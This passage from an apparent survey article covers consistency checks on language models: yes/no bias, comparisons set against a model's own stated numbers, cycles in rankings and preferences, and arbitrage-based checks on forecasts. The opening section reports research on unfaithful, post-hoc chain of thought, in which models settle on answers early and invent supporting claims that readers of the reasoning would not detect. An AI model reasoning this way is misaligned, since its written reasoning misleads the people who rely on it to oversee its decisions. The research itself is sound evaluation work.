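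However, the probe predicts the leaning of a group of questions, not the answer to any one question. It was also the best of many probes tried at different layers and positions in the prompt. It used the model's activity at a colon, and the only fixed colon in the study's printed prompt comes before the question. If the probe used that colon, the model had processed the topic but not yet the comparison, so it can't have chosen an answer by then.

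*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports stronger evidence of this kind, from five small models and four yes/no tasks. Probes predicted the models' answers just before the reasoning began. They did this well on three tasks but less well on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped the models most. Pushing a model's internal activity towards the opposite answer often changed the answer, and the model then made up support for it, such as the claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Deleting the written reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with a misleading argument changed more. Early leanings can therefore steer the reasoning, at least in small models, but they don't always decide the answer.

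Reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) caution in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't by itself prove its reasoning unfaithful. The same caution applies when a model leans towards "yes" without mentioning it.

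The swapped questions are good evidence that something other than the facts affects some answers, and that readers of the reasoning wouldn't notice it. They are weaker evidence that the model chose its answer in advance, since faulty recall could also explain the contradictions. An experiment could separate the two explanations by stating both page counts in the question. If the contradictions disappeared, faulty recall would be the more likely cause.

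Using obscure entities probably also raises the rates. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models are more likely to reason unfaithfully on questions where their beliefs are weak.

### Yes/no bias in newer models

The models in the swapped-question study date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and none is current. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with later models. Other tests have found yes/no biases in models from 2026, though on different tasks.

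In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short premises with words such as "probably" and "might" and asked what followed. They measured accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and questions whose correct answer was "no", and used the lower figure as the score. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses scores 0.5. Only nine models scored above 0.5, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.64) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.57). GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.46.

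These scores exaggerate the bias of the strongest models. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and some of their questions used the form "Does it not follow that...?", which can sound like a request for agreement. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored at least 60 points lower on that form than on other negated questions. On questions without negation, Opus 4.7 showed almost no bias: it was right 89% of the time when the conclusion followed and 87% when it didn't. Sonnet 4.6 was still biased, with 99% and 65%.

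The direction of the bias varies. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a tendency to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing, while Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards "yes". The direction can even vary within one model. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B judged 480 pairs, each a statement and its negation. The probabilities it assigned to the first word of its answer favoured "no" for both statements in 196 pairs and "yes" for both in 4. When it stated a probability in words instead, it favoured "yes" for both in 47 pairs and "no" for both in 10.

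## Comparisons checked against a model's own numbers and rankings

Models that compared two novels in both directions sometimes changed the page counts when the titles were swapped, so it was unclear what they would have said about each book alone. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked for the facts and the comparison in separate prompts. One prompt asks how long a river is, and another asks which of two rivers is longer. The model should pick the river for which it gave the larger number.

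### Three measures from two kinds of question

Lehmann and colleagues calculate three percentages over the same pairs:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of direct comparisons that are correct.
- Numerical accuracy is the share of comparisons that the model would get right by following its own numbers, however inaccurate those numbers are.
- Internal consistency is the share of direct comparisons that agree with the order of the model's own numbers.

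The Danube is about 2,850 km long and the Rhine about 1,230 km. Suppose a model estimates their lengths as 2,600 km and 1,400 km, which are both wrong but in the right order. If the model then picks the Rhine as the longer river, it contradicts its own numbers and gets the comparison wrong, even though its estimates were accurate enough to answer correctly.

| Danube and Rhine, as stated | River picked as longer | Numbers in the right order? | Comparison correct? | Consistent? |
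|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 km and 1,400 km | Danube | yes | yes | yes |
| 2,600 km and 1,400 km | Rhine | yes | no | no |
| 1,200 km and 1,500 km | Rhine | no | no | yes |
| 1,200 km and 1,500 km | Danube | no | yes | no |

Internal consistency compares a model's answers with each other, but the accuracy of its numbers and the accuracy of its comparisons limit how consistent it can be. If a model's numbers order 80% of pairs correctly and its comparisons are right for only 60%, the comparisons must contradict the numbers on at least 20% of pairs.

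The test covers ten attributes: atomic numbers of elements, heights of buildings and mountains, populations of cities and countries, lengths of rivers, capacities of stadiums, student numbers at universities, hotness of chilli peppers and social media followings of famous people. The values come from Wikidata, a public database, with up to 1,000 entries per attribute. Each entry is compared with one from the lower half of the values and one from the upper half, so some comparisons are close and others are easy.

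For every pair, the models answered 12 comparison prompts. Three wordings asked for the larger item and three for the smaller, each with the two names in both orders. Three more wordings asked for each item's number, and Lehmann and colleagues kept the answer the model gave the highest probability. They tested ten open models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

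### Better numbers than comparisons

Numerical accuracy was well above accuracy on the pairwise comparisons. The smallest models did barely better than chance on the comparisons, and the larger ones did better. But Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had higher numerical accuracy than some models several times their size, even though they did worse than those models on the comparisons.

Some of the gap between numbers and comparisons comes from the design. Each number is the most confident of three answers, while the comparisons count all 12 prompts, including those on which the order of the names misled the model. A prompt about a single river can't have that problem. When a reply contained several numbers, the program also chose the one closest to the truth. A fairer test would use the model's most frequent choice over the 12 prompts.

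Llama3-8B's numbers may also look better than they were. Lehmann and colleagues dropped pairs where the program found no usable number, which happened in 11.4% of cases on average and 47.6% for one attribute. If the model mostly failed to give numbers for obscure items, the remaining pairs were easier. This can't explain Mistral-7B's result, because its numerical failure rate was only 0.8%.

The constraint itself is faulty for cities. The number prompts ask for the population including the metropolitan area, but the comparison prompts ask only which city has the larger population. Rome has more people than Paris within the city limits but far fewer in its metropolitan area. A model could answer all three questions correctly and still count as inconsistent. The other nine attributes don't have this problem.

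### Order, fame and word association

Lehmann and colleagues tested three cues that might make a model's comparison disagree with the numbers. The model might favor the first or second name, pick the better-known item as the larger one, or pick the name that occurs in similar contexts to words such as "longest" and "largest". By this last measure, the Mystic River (113 km) seems longer than the Bega River (256 km).

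These cues are hard to separate from knowledge because they are often right. The more popular country had the larger population in 68% of pairs, for example. (Among chemical elements, the more popular one had the higher atomic number only 24% of the time, since hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are light.) The researchers therefore selected a balanced subset in which each cue favoured the correct answer exactly half the time, independently of the others and of whether the model's own numbers had the right order. They then calculated a risk ratio for each cue:

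risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the correct answer ÷ accuracy when it favours the wrong one.

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. Of the three cues, the order of the names had the largest effect in every model. Its ratio was almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B. A model would have a ratio of 2 if, for example, it were right two thirds of the time when the larger item was in its preferred position and one third of the time otherwise. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. Whether a model's own numbers were in the right order mattered more in larger models, with a ratio of about 1.5 for the largest. In most of the small and medium-sized models, this mattered less than the order of the names.

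A simple statistical model given only these three cues predicted 59% of Llama3-1B's choices, 70% of OLMo2-7B's and 64–65% of those made by the three largest models, where chance would be 50%. For the smallest models, this was more accurate than predicting that they would follow their own numbers. The figure for the largest models is weaker evidence of shortcuts, because this part of the study used all the pairs, and a model using accurate knowledge would often make the choices the cues predict.

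The larger models were more likely to follow their numbers when the two values were far apart and when the numbers were accurate. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that these models choose between two strategies and use their knowledge when it is reliable. But a model with a single strategy, comparing two rough internal estimates each time, could produce the same pattern. Its answer would agree with its stated numbers more often when the gap was large, and the cues would decide the answer when the gap was small. The study looked only at the models' outputs, which can't distinguish these two explanations.

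### When the model reasons first

Step-by-step reasoning should help, since a model can write down both numbers and compare them. With up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, the three Qwen3 models gained 5 to 9 points on average in pairwise accuracy and nearly as much in internal consistency. The effects of order, popularity and word association became negligible in the two larger models, but order still had a strong effect on Qwen3-1.7B.

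Consistency remained well below 100%, partly because the model's reasoning often contained different numbers from those it had given before. Asked directly, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 m and the Grand Colombier at 1,686 m. When it reasoned about which was lower, it recalled 1,482 m and 1,547 m and picked Mount Davis. This answer follows from the recalled heights and is correct, since the true heights are 979 m and 1,534 m. It counts as inconsistent only because the heights given without reasoning put the Grand Colombier lower. The contradiction is between two attempts to recall the heights, so it would be fairer to let the model also reason when asked for a single number.

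In all three reasoning examples that Lehmann and colleagues print, the comparison was right but the separately stated numbers were in the wrong order. An evaluator who changed the comparisons to match the numbers would have introduced three errors.

### From pairs to a whole ranking

A model's comparisons can contradict each other even if it never states a number. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked models about every ordered pair in a set, such as whether one work of art came out before or after another. A set of N items has N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so 20 works require 380 questions.

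Each answer becomes an arrow in a directed graph, pointing from the work the model puts earlier to the one it puts later. "A is before B" and "B is after A" both give an arrow from A to B. If the model's answers are consistent, all the works fit in a line with every arrow pointing forward.

A model might answer that the novel *Life of Pi* (2001) came out before the film *King Arthur* (2004), *King Arthur* before the film *Avatar* (2009), and *Avatar* before *Life of Pi*, and give matching answers when the names are swapped. No two of these answers conflict, so a test that only reverses questions would not detect the error. But following the arrows in the graph of answers leads from *Life of Pi* back to itself, which would mean that the novel came out before its own release. This loop is called a cycle, and a set of answers is consistent exactly when its graph has no cycles. Asai and Hajishirzi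 used such chains to generate training questions, while Lin and colleagues use them to count contradictions.

Reversing the answers about any one of the three pairs would break this cycle, so the graph alone doesn't show which pair is wrong.

For compass directions, Lin and colleagues check the east-west and north-south axes separately, using a graph for each, because an answer that one city is northeast of another implies that it is both further east and further north.

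### Counting the contradictions

A natural measure of inconsistency is the smallest number of answers that must be reversed to remove every cycle. Computing it requires finding the order that contradicts the fewest answers, and 20 items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. This is the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is NP-complete, so in practice no known method solves all large cases quickly.

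Lin and colleagues use a shortcut. They count the arrows that point to each item and sort the items by that count, because an early work should have few works before it. They then count the answers that contradict this order:

inconsistency score = contradicted answers ÷ (N(N − 1)/2).

The denominator is half the number of answers because reversing at most half of them is always enough to make them fit a single order. If one order contradicts more than half of the answers, the opposite order contradicts fewer than half. A model that always answered "before" would contradict itself on every pair and score 100%.

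In the three-item example, there are six answers and the denominator is 3. The order *Life of Pi*, *King Arthur*, *Avatar* contradicts two answers, for a score of 67%. Each work has two arrows pointing to it, so sorting by arrows gives a three-way tie. Breaking the tie could produce the order *Life of Pi*, *Avatar*, *King Arthur*, which contradicts four answers. The shortcut can therefore overstate the inconsistency but never understate it.

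As a check, Lin and colleagues used a second method that gives every item a position x on a line and gradually moves the items to satisfy as many answers as possible. For each answer that item i comes before item j, the penalty is

max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ),

which is zero only if i is at least one unit ahead of j. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.98. That shows that they rank models alike, but both can be too high. For Qwen2-7B's north–south answers about US states, sorting by arrows gave 20.7% and the second method 15.8%, so the first was about 5 points or more above the minimum.

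The approximation was avoidable for sets this small. An ordinary computer can quickly find the exact best order of 20 items by working through about a million subsets (2²⁰). *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), which looks for cycles in the verdicts of models that grade text, computes both the exact minimum, using integer programming, and a fast approximation.

### What the scores were

The models date from 2024 and 2025. Lower scores are better:

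| Model | Art, release dates | Older figures, birth dates | Recent figures, birth dates | US cities, east–west / north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.68% | 9.50% | 1.05% | 0.0% / 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.21% | 13.68% | 1.07% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| o4-mini | 14.74% | 14.74% | 3.68% | 0.5% / 1.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.94% | 25.93% | 27.03% | 82.2% / 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.68% | 61.05% | 49.60% | 62.6% / 43.5% |
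| Qwen3-235B | 21.16% | 57.14% | 62.96% | 74.8% / 75.1% |

The best scores reflect very few contradictions. On the art dates, 3.68% is 7 in 190, and 4.21% is 8 in 190. Ties may account for many of these. The 20 works all came out between 2000 and 2009, so at least ten pairs must share a year, and the models could answer only "before" or "after". A model with accurate years but no information about months would have to guess on those pairs and would contradict itself on about half of them, for a score of about 2.6%.

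Gaps in knowledge probably matter for the birth dates too. The older figures include medieval poets such as Wace and Hugh Primas, whose birth dates historians don't know for certain, while the recent ones include Michael Jackson and Steve Jobs.

The smaller models' scores are too high for ties to explain. Lin and colleagues found that models gave different dates for the same event, preferred "before" to "after" (much as other models lean towards "yes" or "no"), or discussed the two items in reverse order without reversing the answer. Many also made mistakes with the negative numbers used for western longitudes, which fits Llama-3-8B's much worse score on east–west questions. The check detects such errors only when they are erratic. A model that misread every longitude in the same way would reverse the map of the United States from east to west, but its answers would be consistent and it would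 score 0%.

Qwen3-235B's results look suspicious because it is by far the largest of the three weak models. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every point on an invented map, it scored 62.6% and 72.7% on the two axes, while GPT-4o made no errors. A model that large shouldn't find it so hard to compare two given numbers, so its errors may come from the format of its answers.

Lin and colleagues also tried to make two small models more consistent by training them on the dates and coordinates themselves. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the art dates rose from 15% to 80%, but its inconsistency on the comparisons fell by only 1.2 points. Qwen2-7B learned fewer facts, and its inconsistency rose on all five sets, by 9 to 23 points. Like Lehmann and colleagues' results, this suggests that a model can store a number without using it in a comparison.

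### Preferences, where no answer is correct

The same checks work on questions that cannot have a gold answer. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models that estimate what a person would pay from a short description of the person's tastes. In some prompts, the models had to estimate the most the person would pay for one item. In others, they were given two priced offers and had to estimate how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

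Suppose a model says that somebody would pay up to $200 for room A, listed at $150, and up to $260 for room B, listed at $180. Room A is then a bargain by $50 and room B by $80, so B could cost $30 more before A became as attractive. In general, if U is the most the person would pay and p is the listed price, the price change should be

r = (U_B − p_B) − (U_A − p_A).

If the model's answer is instead that B would have to be $20 cheaper, a booking program using the separate valuations would choose B, and one using the direct comparison would choose A.

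Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so that random variation between replies would not count as inconsistency. They used 48 comparisons of flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In the table below, a conflict is a statistically significant difference between the two estimates, and a reversal is a conflict in which the estimates clearly favour different offers. The last column gives the typical error, as a percentage of price, that remains after fitting a single set of valuations to all the hotel answers.

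| Model | Conflicts, of 48 | Reversals, of 48 | Remaining error, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 | 6 | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 | 4 | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | 1 | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 | 2 | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 5 | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 | 1 | 44.9% |

Qwen had the fewest conflicts and the largest error. Its replies probably varied more from one call to the next, which makes a real difference harder to detect. A low count of significant conflicts therefore doesn't mean a model is consistent. For flights and apartments, the remaining error was only 1.6% to 6.1% for all six models.

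The formula also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person at any price. Somebody with a fixed budget might value two rooms differently and still give the same maximum for both, so some conflicts could come from a sensible reading of the person's description. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, though people also contradict themselves about prices.

Dollar amounts allow a stricter test than checking for cycles. If B is better than A by $10 and C is better than B by $10, then C should be better than A by $20. An answer of $50 would not create a cycle, but it would be inconsistent with the $20 total. In comparisons of this kind, between 6% and 69% of the direct answers differed significantly from the sum of the steps, depending on the model.

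Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, used the cycle-based measure on choices that are purely a matter of taste, between names, invented cities or numbers. They put each pair in both orders with 50 different wordings and took the majority choice. An approximately best ranking still contradicted 7% of the choices between names, 9% for cities and 17% for numbers. (These are shares of all the choices, so Lin and colleagues' formula would give figures twice as high.)

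For numbers, the share of choices that led to contradictions ranged from 0.2% with the wording "Which one would you put first?" to a third with "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" The first wording prompts the model to sort the numbers by size, which is easy to do consistently. High consistency here shows that the model had a simple rule to follow, but it is weak evidence of stable preferences.

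Other studies count cycles among three items at a time. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices do. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when the models judged long answers to questions. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that the rate falls below 1% for the largest models it tested. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also found fewer cycles in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models on one set of choices. On a second set, after removing models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation was −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

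A cycle in a model's preferences doesn't have to be a mistake. Suppose a model draws on three rankings equally often: A, B, C; then B, C, A; then C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but the model will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a mixture of rankings predicts models' choices better than a single ranking. This doesn't excuse cycles in factual comparisons, such as which river is longer, because each river has only one length.

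The defence also has limits that an evaluator can test. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a model of choice in which each decision follows a consistent ranking, but the ranking can vary between decisions. Any one ranking of three items satisfies at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the probabilities of these three choices add up to at most 2 for any mixture of rankings. The example above reaches that limit. If a language model made each of the three choices 90% of the time, the total would be 2.7, which no mixture of consistent rankings could produce.

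## Forecasts that must rise, fall or add up

There is no recorded correct answer to how much a person would pay for a hotel room. A question about the future will eventually have one, but an evaluator can't check a forecast for 2040 until then. Evaluators can test a model on past events immediately, but the model may have learned the outcomes from its training data. Even a known outcome is weak evidence about a single forecast. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen, 70% may still have been a sensible estimate.

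Answer-to-answer constraints avoid the wait, because the evaluator can compare forecasts with each other on the day the model makes them.

### A record that cannot get slower

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 what the men's 100-metre sprint record would be by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Only a faster time can replace a record, so the answers must not rise from one date to the next. For other questions, such as how many people have climbed Mount Everest, the answers must not fall. The test had 50 such questions, about sports records, human feats and running totals such as the number of new medicines approved.

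The score uses Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares two orderings regardless of the size of the gaps between values. Suppose a model gives the forecasts below. The correct order runs from the slowest record to the fastest.

| Year | Forecast (seconds) | Place by year | Place by forecast, slowest first | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9.55 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2028 | 9.52 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
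| 2032 | 9.48 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2036 | 9.57 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 2040 | 9.45 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12. For n forecasts without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4.

The violation score is (1 − ρ)/2, which is 0.3 here. It is 0 when the forecasts are in the right order and 1 when the order is exactly reversed. Forecasts in random order would score 0.5 on average.

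Fluri and colleagues called a violation strong if it scored above 0.2, which is lenient. If the only error were that the forecasts for 2028 and 2032 were swapped, the score would be 0.05, even though the record would get slower between those years. The size of the error doesn't affect the score, so a forecast of 12 seconds for 2036 would score the same 0.3 as one of 9.57. Consistent forecasts in which the record stands for some years and then falls score slightly above zero under the usual treatment of ties. With five forecasts, that score never exceeds 0.15, so ties in such forecasts can raise the averages but not the number of strong violations.

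GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 21 of the 50 questions (42%) and GPT-4 on 8 (16%). Each forecast was the median of three responses at temperature 0. When the researchers instead took the median of six responses that varied more, the rates fell to 26% and 12%, so some of the contradictions were probably noise. Another check compared forecasts for paraphrases of the same question, and noise doesn't explain most of the contradictions there. GPT-3.5-turbo's forecasts differed by more than 0.2 on about 30% of the paraphrased questions, but on only 6% of questions repeated word for word.

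GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). It strongly violated the rule in 58.8% of question groups, compared with 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The score for this check was the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 reached the threshold for a strong violation. For an event and its opposite, the two probabilities had to add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. This makes the violation rates for different checks hard to compare.

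### Contradictions as a trader's profit

Two of the same researchers later helped develop a common scale. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten relations between forecasts, including these three:

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | If rain has a 30% chance, no rain has 70% |
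| Consequence | If P implies Q, P can't be likelier than Q | Winning a cup can't be likelier than reaching the final |
| Conditional probability | The chance of P, times the chance of Q given P, equals the chance of both | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |

Their main measure treats forecasts as prices. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. A trader could sell two bets, one on each outcome and each paying $1 if it wins, for a total of $1.10, and would pay out only $1 whatever happened. This kind of risk-free profit from contradictory prices is called arbitrage.

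At fixed prices the trader could repeat this forever, so Paleka and colleagues assume a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves a probability from p to p′ receives log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative. The violation is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For a forecast f of an event and g of its opposite, it is

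V(f, g) = −2 log(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)).

With natural logarithms, 0.5 and 0.6 give

V = −2 log(√0.20 + √0.30) = −2 log(0.9949) ≈ 0.010.

The trader earns this by moving the two probabilities to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the first trade loses 0.106 and the second gains 0.117. If it doesn't happen, the first gains 0.096 and the second loses 0.086. The profit is about 0.010 either way.

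Paleka and colleagues counted a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. Because the measure uses logarithms, it is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but their violation is 0.057, more than five times as large. The larger violation is reasonable because the first forecast implies an 11% chance of the opposite outcome, while the second forecast for that outcome is 1%.

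### Writing the groups of questions

More than 500 of the base questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 242 of these passed a check for clear wording and criteria. A language model wrote the others from news articles. Because an article reports that something happened, questions based on it tend to have the answer "yes", so the model also changed names and other details to produce questions with the answer "no". All the events took place after the tested models' training data ended, and their outcomes were known by September 2024.

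GPT-4o then wrote the related questions. Negation needs one base question, but conditional probability needs two. Random pairs can be absurd, such as the value of SpaceX given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a model rated 2,000 pairs for relevance and the researchers kept the top 200 for each check. Finally, GPT-4o rejected groups that didn't have the intended relation, for example because the criteria for the second question weren't the opposite of those for the first. Since the same model wrote and verified the groups, some faulty ones may have passed.

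The forecasters were language models from 2024, with or without step-by-step reasoning, and each answered every question separately. One of them, o1-mini, failed 58% of the negation checks built from the real questions, 41% of the conditional probability checks and 27% of the consequence checks. The consequence rate is lower partly because an inequality is easier to satisfy. A model that gave random numbers would fail most negation checks but fewer than half of the consequence checks.

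Newer models do well on some simple checks. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone in 0–10% of cases. Negation is still a problem for some models. In *Beyond Calibration*, the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B stated for a sentence and its opposite should have added up to 1 but were off by 0.12 on average. Only 12% of the pairs were off by more than 0.1, so a few large errors account for much of that average.

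### Do consistent models forecast better?

Once the outcomes are known, the Brier score measures accuracy. It is the average of

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a model that always answered 50% would score 0.25. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's Brier score with its average arbitrage violation. A positive correlation means that the models with larger contradictions were also less accurate.

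| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "P or Q" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The paper's introduction mentions correlations above 0.9 for some checks, but only one of the 40 correlations the paper lists for individual checks is that high, at 0.92. Those 40 cover two sets of questions and two measures of violation. There were at most 15 forecasters, and several were the same model with and without reasoning. With so few forecasters, the highest of 40 correlations is likely to be somewhat inflated by chance.

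Consistency may track forecasting accuracy simply because better models are better at everything. For comparison, the researchers correlated the Brier scores with errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and got 0.55 for the first set of questions and 0.38 for the second. The conditional probability check had a stronger correlation than MMLU on both sets, so it seems to measure something more specific than general ability, but the negation check was not reliably stronger than MMLU.

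More recently, in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the chances that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, with one question per prompt. GPT-OSS-120B gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. A trader who bet a third of a unit on each of the smaller ranges and a third against the combined range would gain about 0.011 whatever the stock did.

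Andrews and Sarkar compute the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by using all 14 forecasts for a stock together, with the total stake capped at one unit. The average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Guaranteed profit differed clearly between the models in 101 of the 105 pairs, compared with 32 for the Brier score.

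This result covers one narrow task and depends on how the questions are asked. GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared when all 14 questions were in a single prompt. The correlation also doesn't have to hold for every forecaster. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a model would be perfectly consistent if it assigned 100% probability to every stock rising by exactly 150% tomorrow.

### Repairing one check at a time

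If consistent models tend to forecast better, making a model more consistent might improve its forecasts. Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by prompting it to write down the opposite question and consider both before answering. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. Each increase amounts to about five groups of questions, so both may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the improvement on negation carried over to the other two checks.

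Paleka and colleagues adjusted the forecasts directly. Their program gets GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for a question and its opposite, finds the consistent probabilities that the trader in the arbitrage measure would choose, and returns the one for the original question. It can repeat this on its own output. They did the same with paraphrases. A third version used expected evidence, the rule that the chance of P must equal the average of its chance if Q happens and its chance if Q doesn't, weighted by how likely Q is. The table gives results on the news questions after four rounds, and lower scores are better.

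| | No repair | Negation repair | Paraphrase repair | Expected-evidence repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Conditional-probability violation | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| Average over all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

The negation repair almost eliminated the contradictions it targeted, but it doubled those on conditional probability and made the forecasts less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that repairs don't reliably help with other checks or with accuracy. The expected-evidence repair was a partial exception. It lowered the average violation on all ten checks and slightly improved the Brier score. But 87% of the conditional-probability groups still failed, compared with 88% before, so the contradictions became smaller but hardly less common. Some of the benefit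 may have come from combining answers to several questions, which tends to cancel out random errors.

Training a model to forecast better doesn't remove every kind of contradiction either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B on forecasting by reinforcement learning, then testing it on questions that Paleka and his co-authors wrote about events up to 2028. Arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall and by 67% on consequence checks, but results on negation checks got worse.

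### Why removing a contradiction can hurt

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, illustrate the difficulty with an election. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the second probability can't be larger than the first. But the contradiction doesn't show whether the first is too low or the second too high.

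One remedy is projection, which replaces the forecasts with the nearest consistent ones, as measured by the sum of the squared changes. Here both become 45%. This has a mathematical guarantee. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, from 2007, proves that for any inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set has a lower total penalty however the events turn out. For the Brier score, projection finds such a set:

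| Result | Total squared error at 40% and 50% | Total squared error at 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 5% | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Does neither | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The guarantee applies only to the total squared error, so the error on one question can still rise. If the candidate loses, the squared error on the first question rises from 0.160 to 0.2025, because the original 40% was closer to the truth. Someone who cares only about that question would have been better off keeping the contradictory forecasts. Caring about only one question is common, because evaluators often invent the second just to test the first.

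### Using the reasons behind the forecasts

Yuan and colleagues argue that the reasoning behind each forecast can help to show which one to change. They started with GPT-5.1, which searched the web and wrote down its reasons along with each probability. The questions came from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set drawn from prediction markets and public data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote three kinds of related question:

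- a complement, which describes the opposite event, so that the two probabilities must add up to 1;
- a partition, a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, so that all the probabilities must add up to 1;
- nested events, such as the two winning margins, whose probabilities may not fall as the event becomes broader.

All three relations are strict, unlike those in which one event only makes another more likely. A language model removed faulty groups. The researchers then checked 150 of the remaining groups by hand and found no errors.

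They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the forecasts and reasons for a group of questions, averaging about seven per group, and give each question a new probability. The training penalised three things about equally: squared error on questions with known outcomes, contradictions within a group, and distance from GPT-5.1's original forecasts. The test used 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026.

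The Brier score on the original questions improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Contradictions fell by 89% for complements, 90% for partitions and 83% for nested events. The complement and partition figures are based on squared errors, which make the change look larger. The root-mean-square gap between a partition's total and 1 fell from about 0.47 to 0.15, or by roughly two thirds.

Yuan and colleagues compared this method with others and with versions of it that lacked one component. Negative numbers indicate improvements over GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

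| Method | Brier score | Contradictions in complements and partitions | Contradictions in nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
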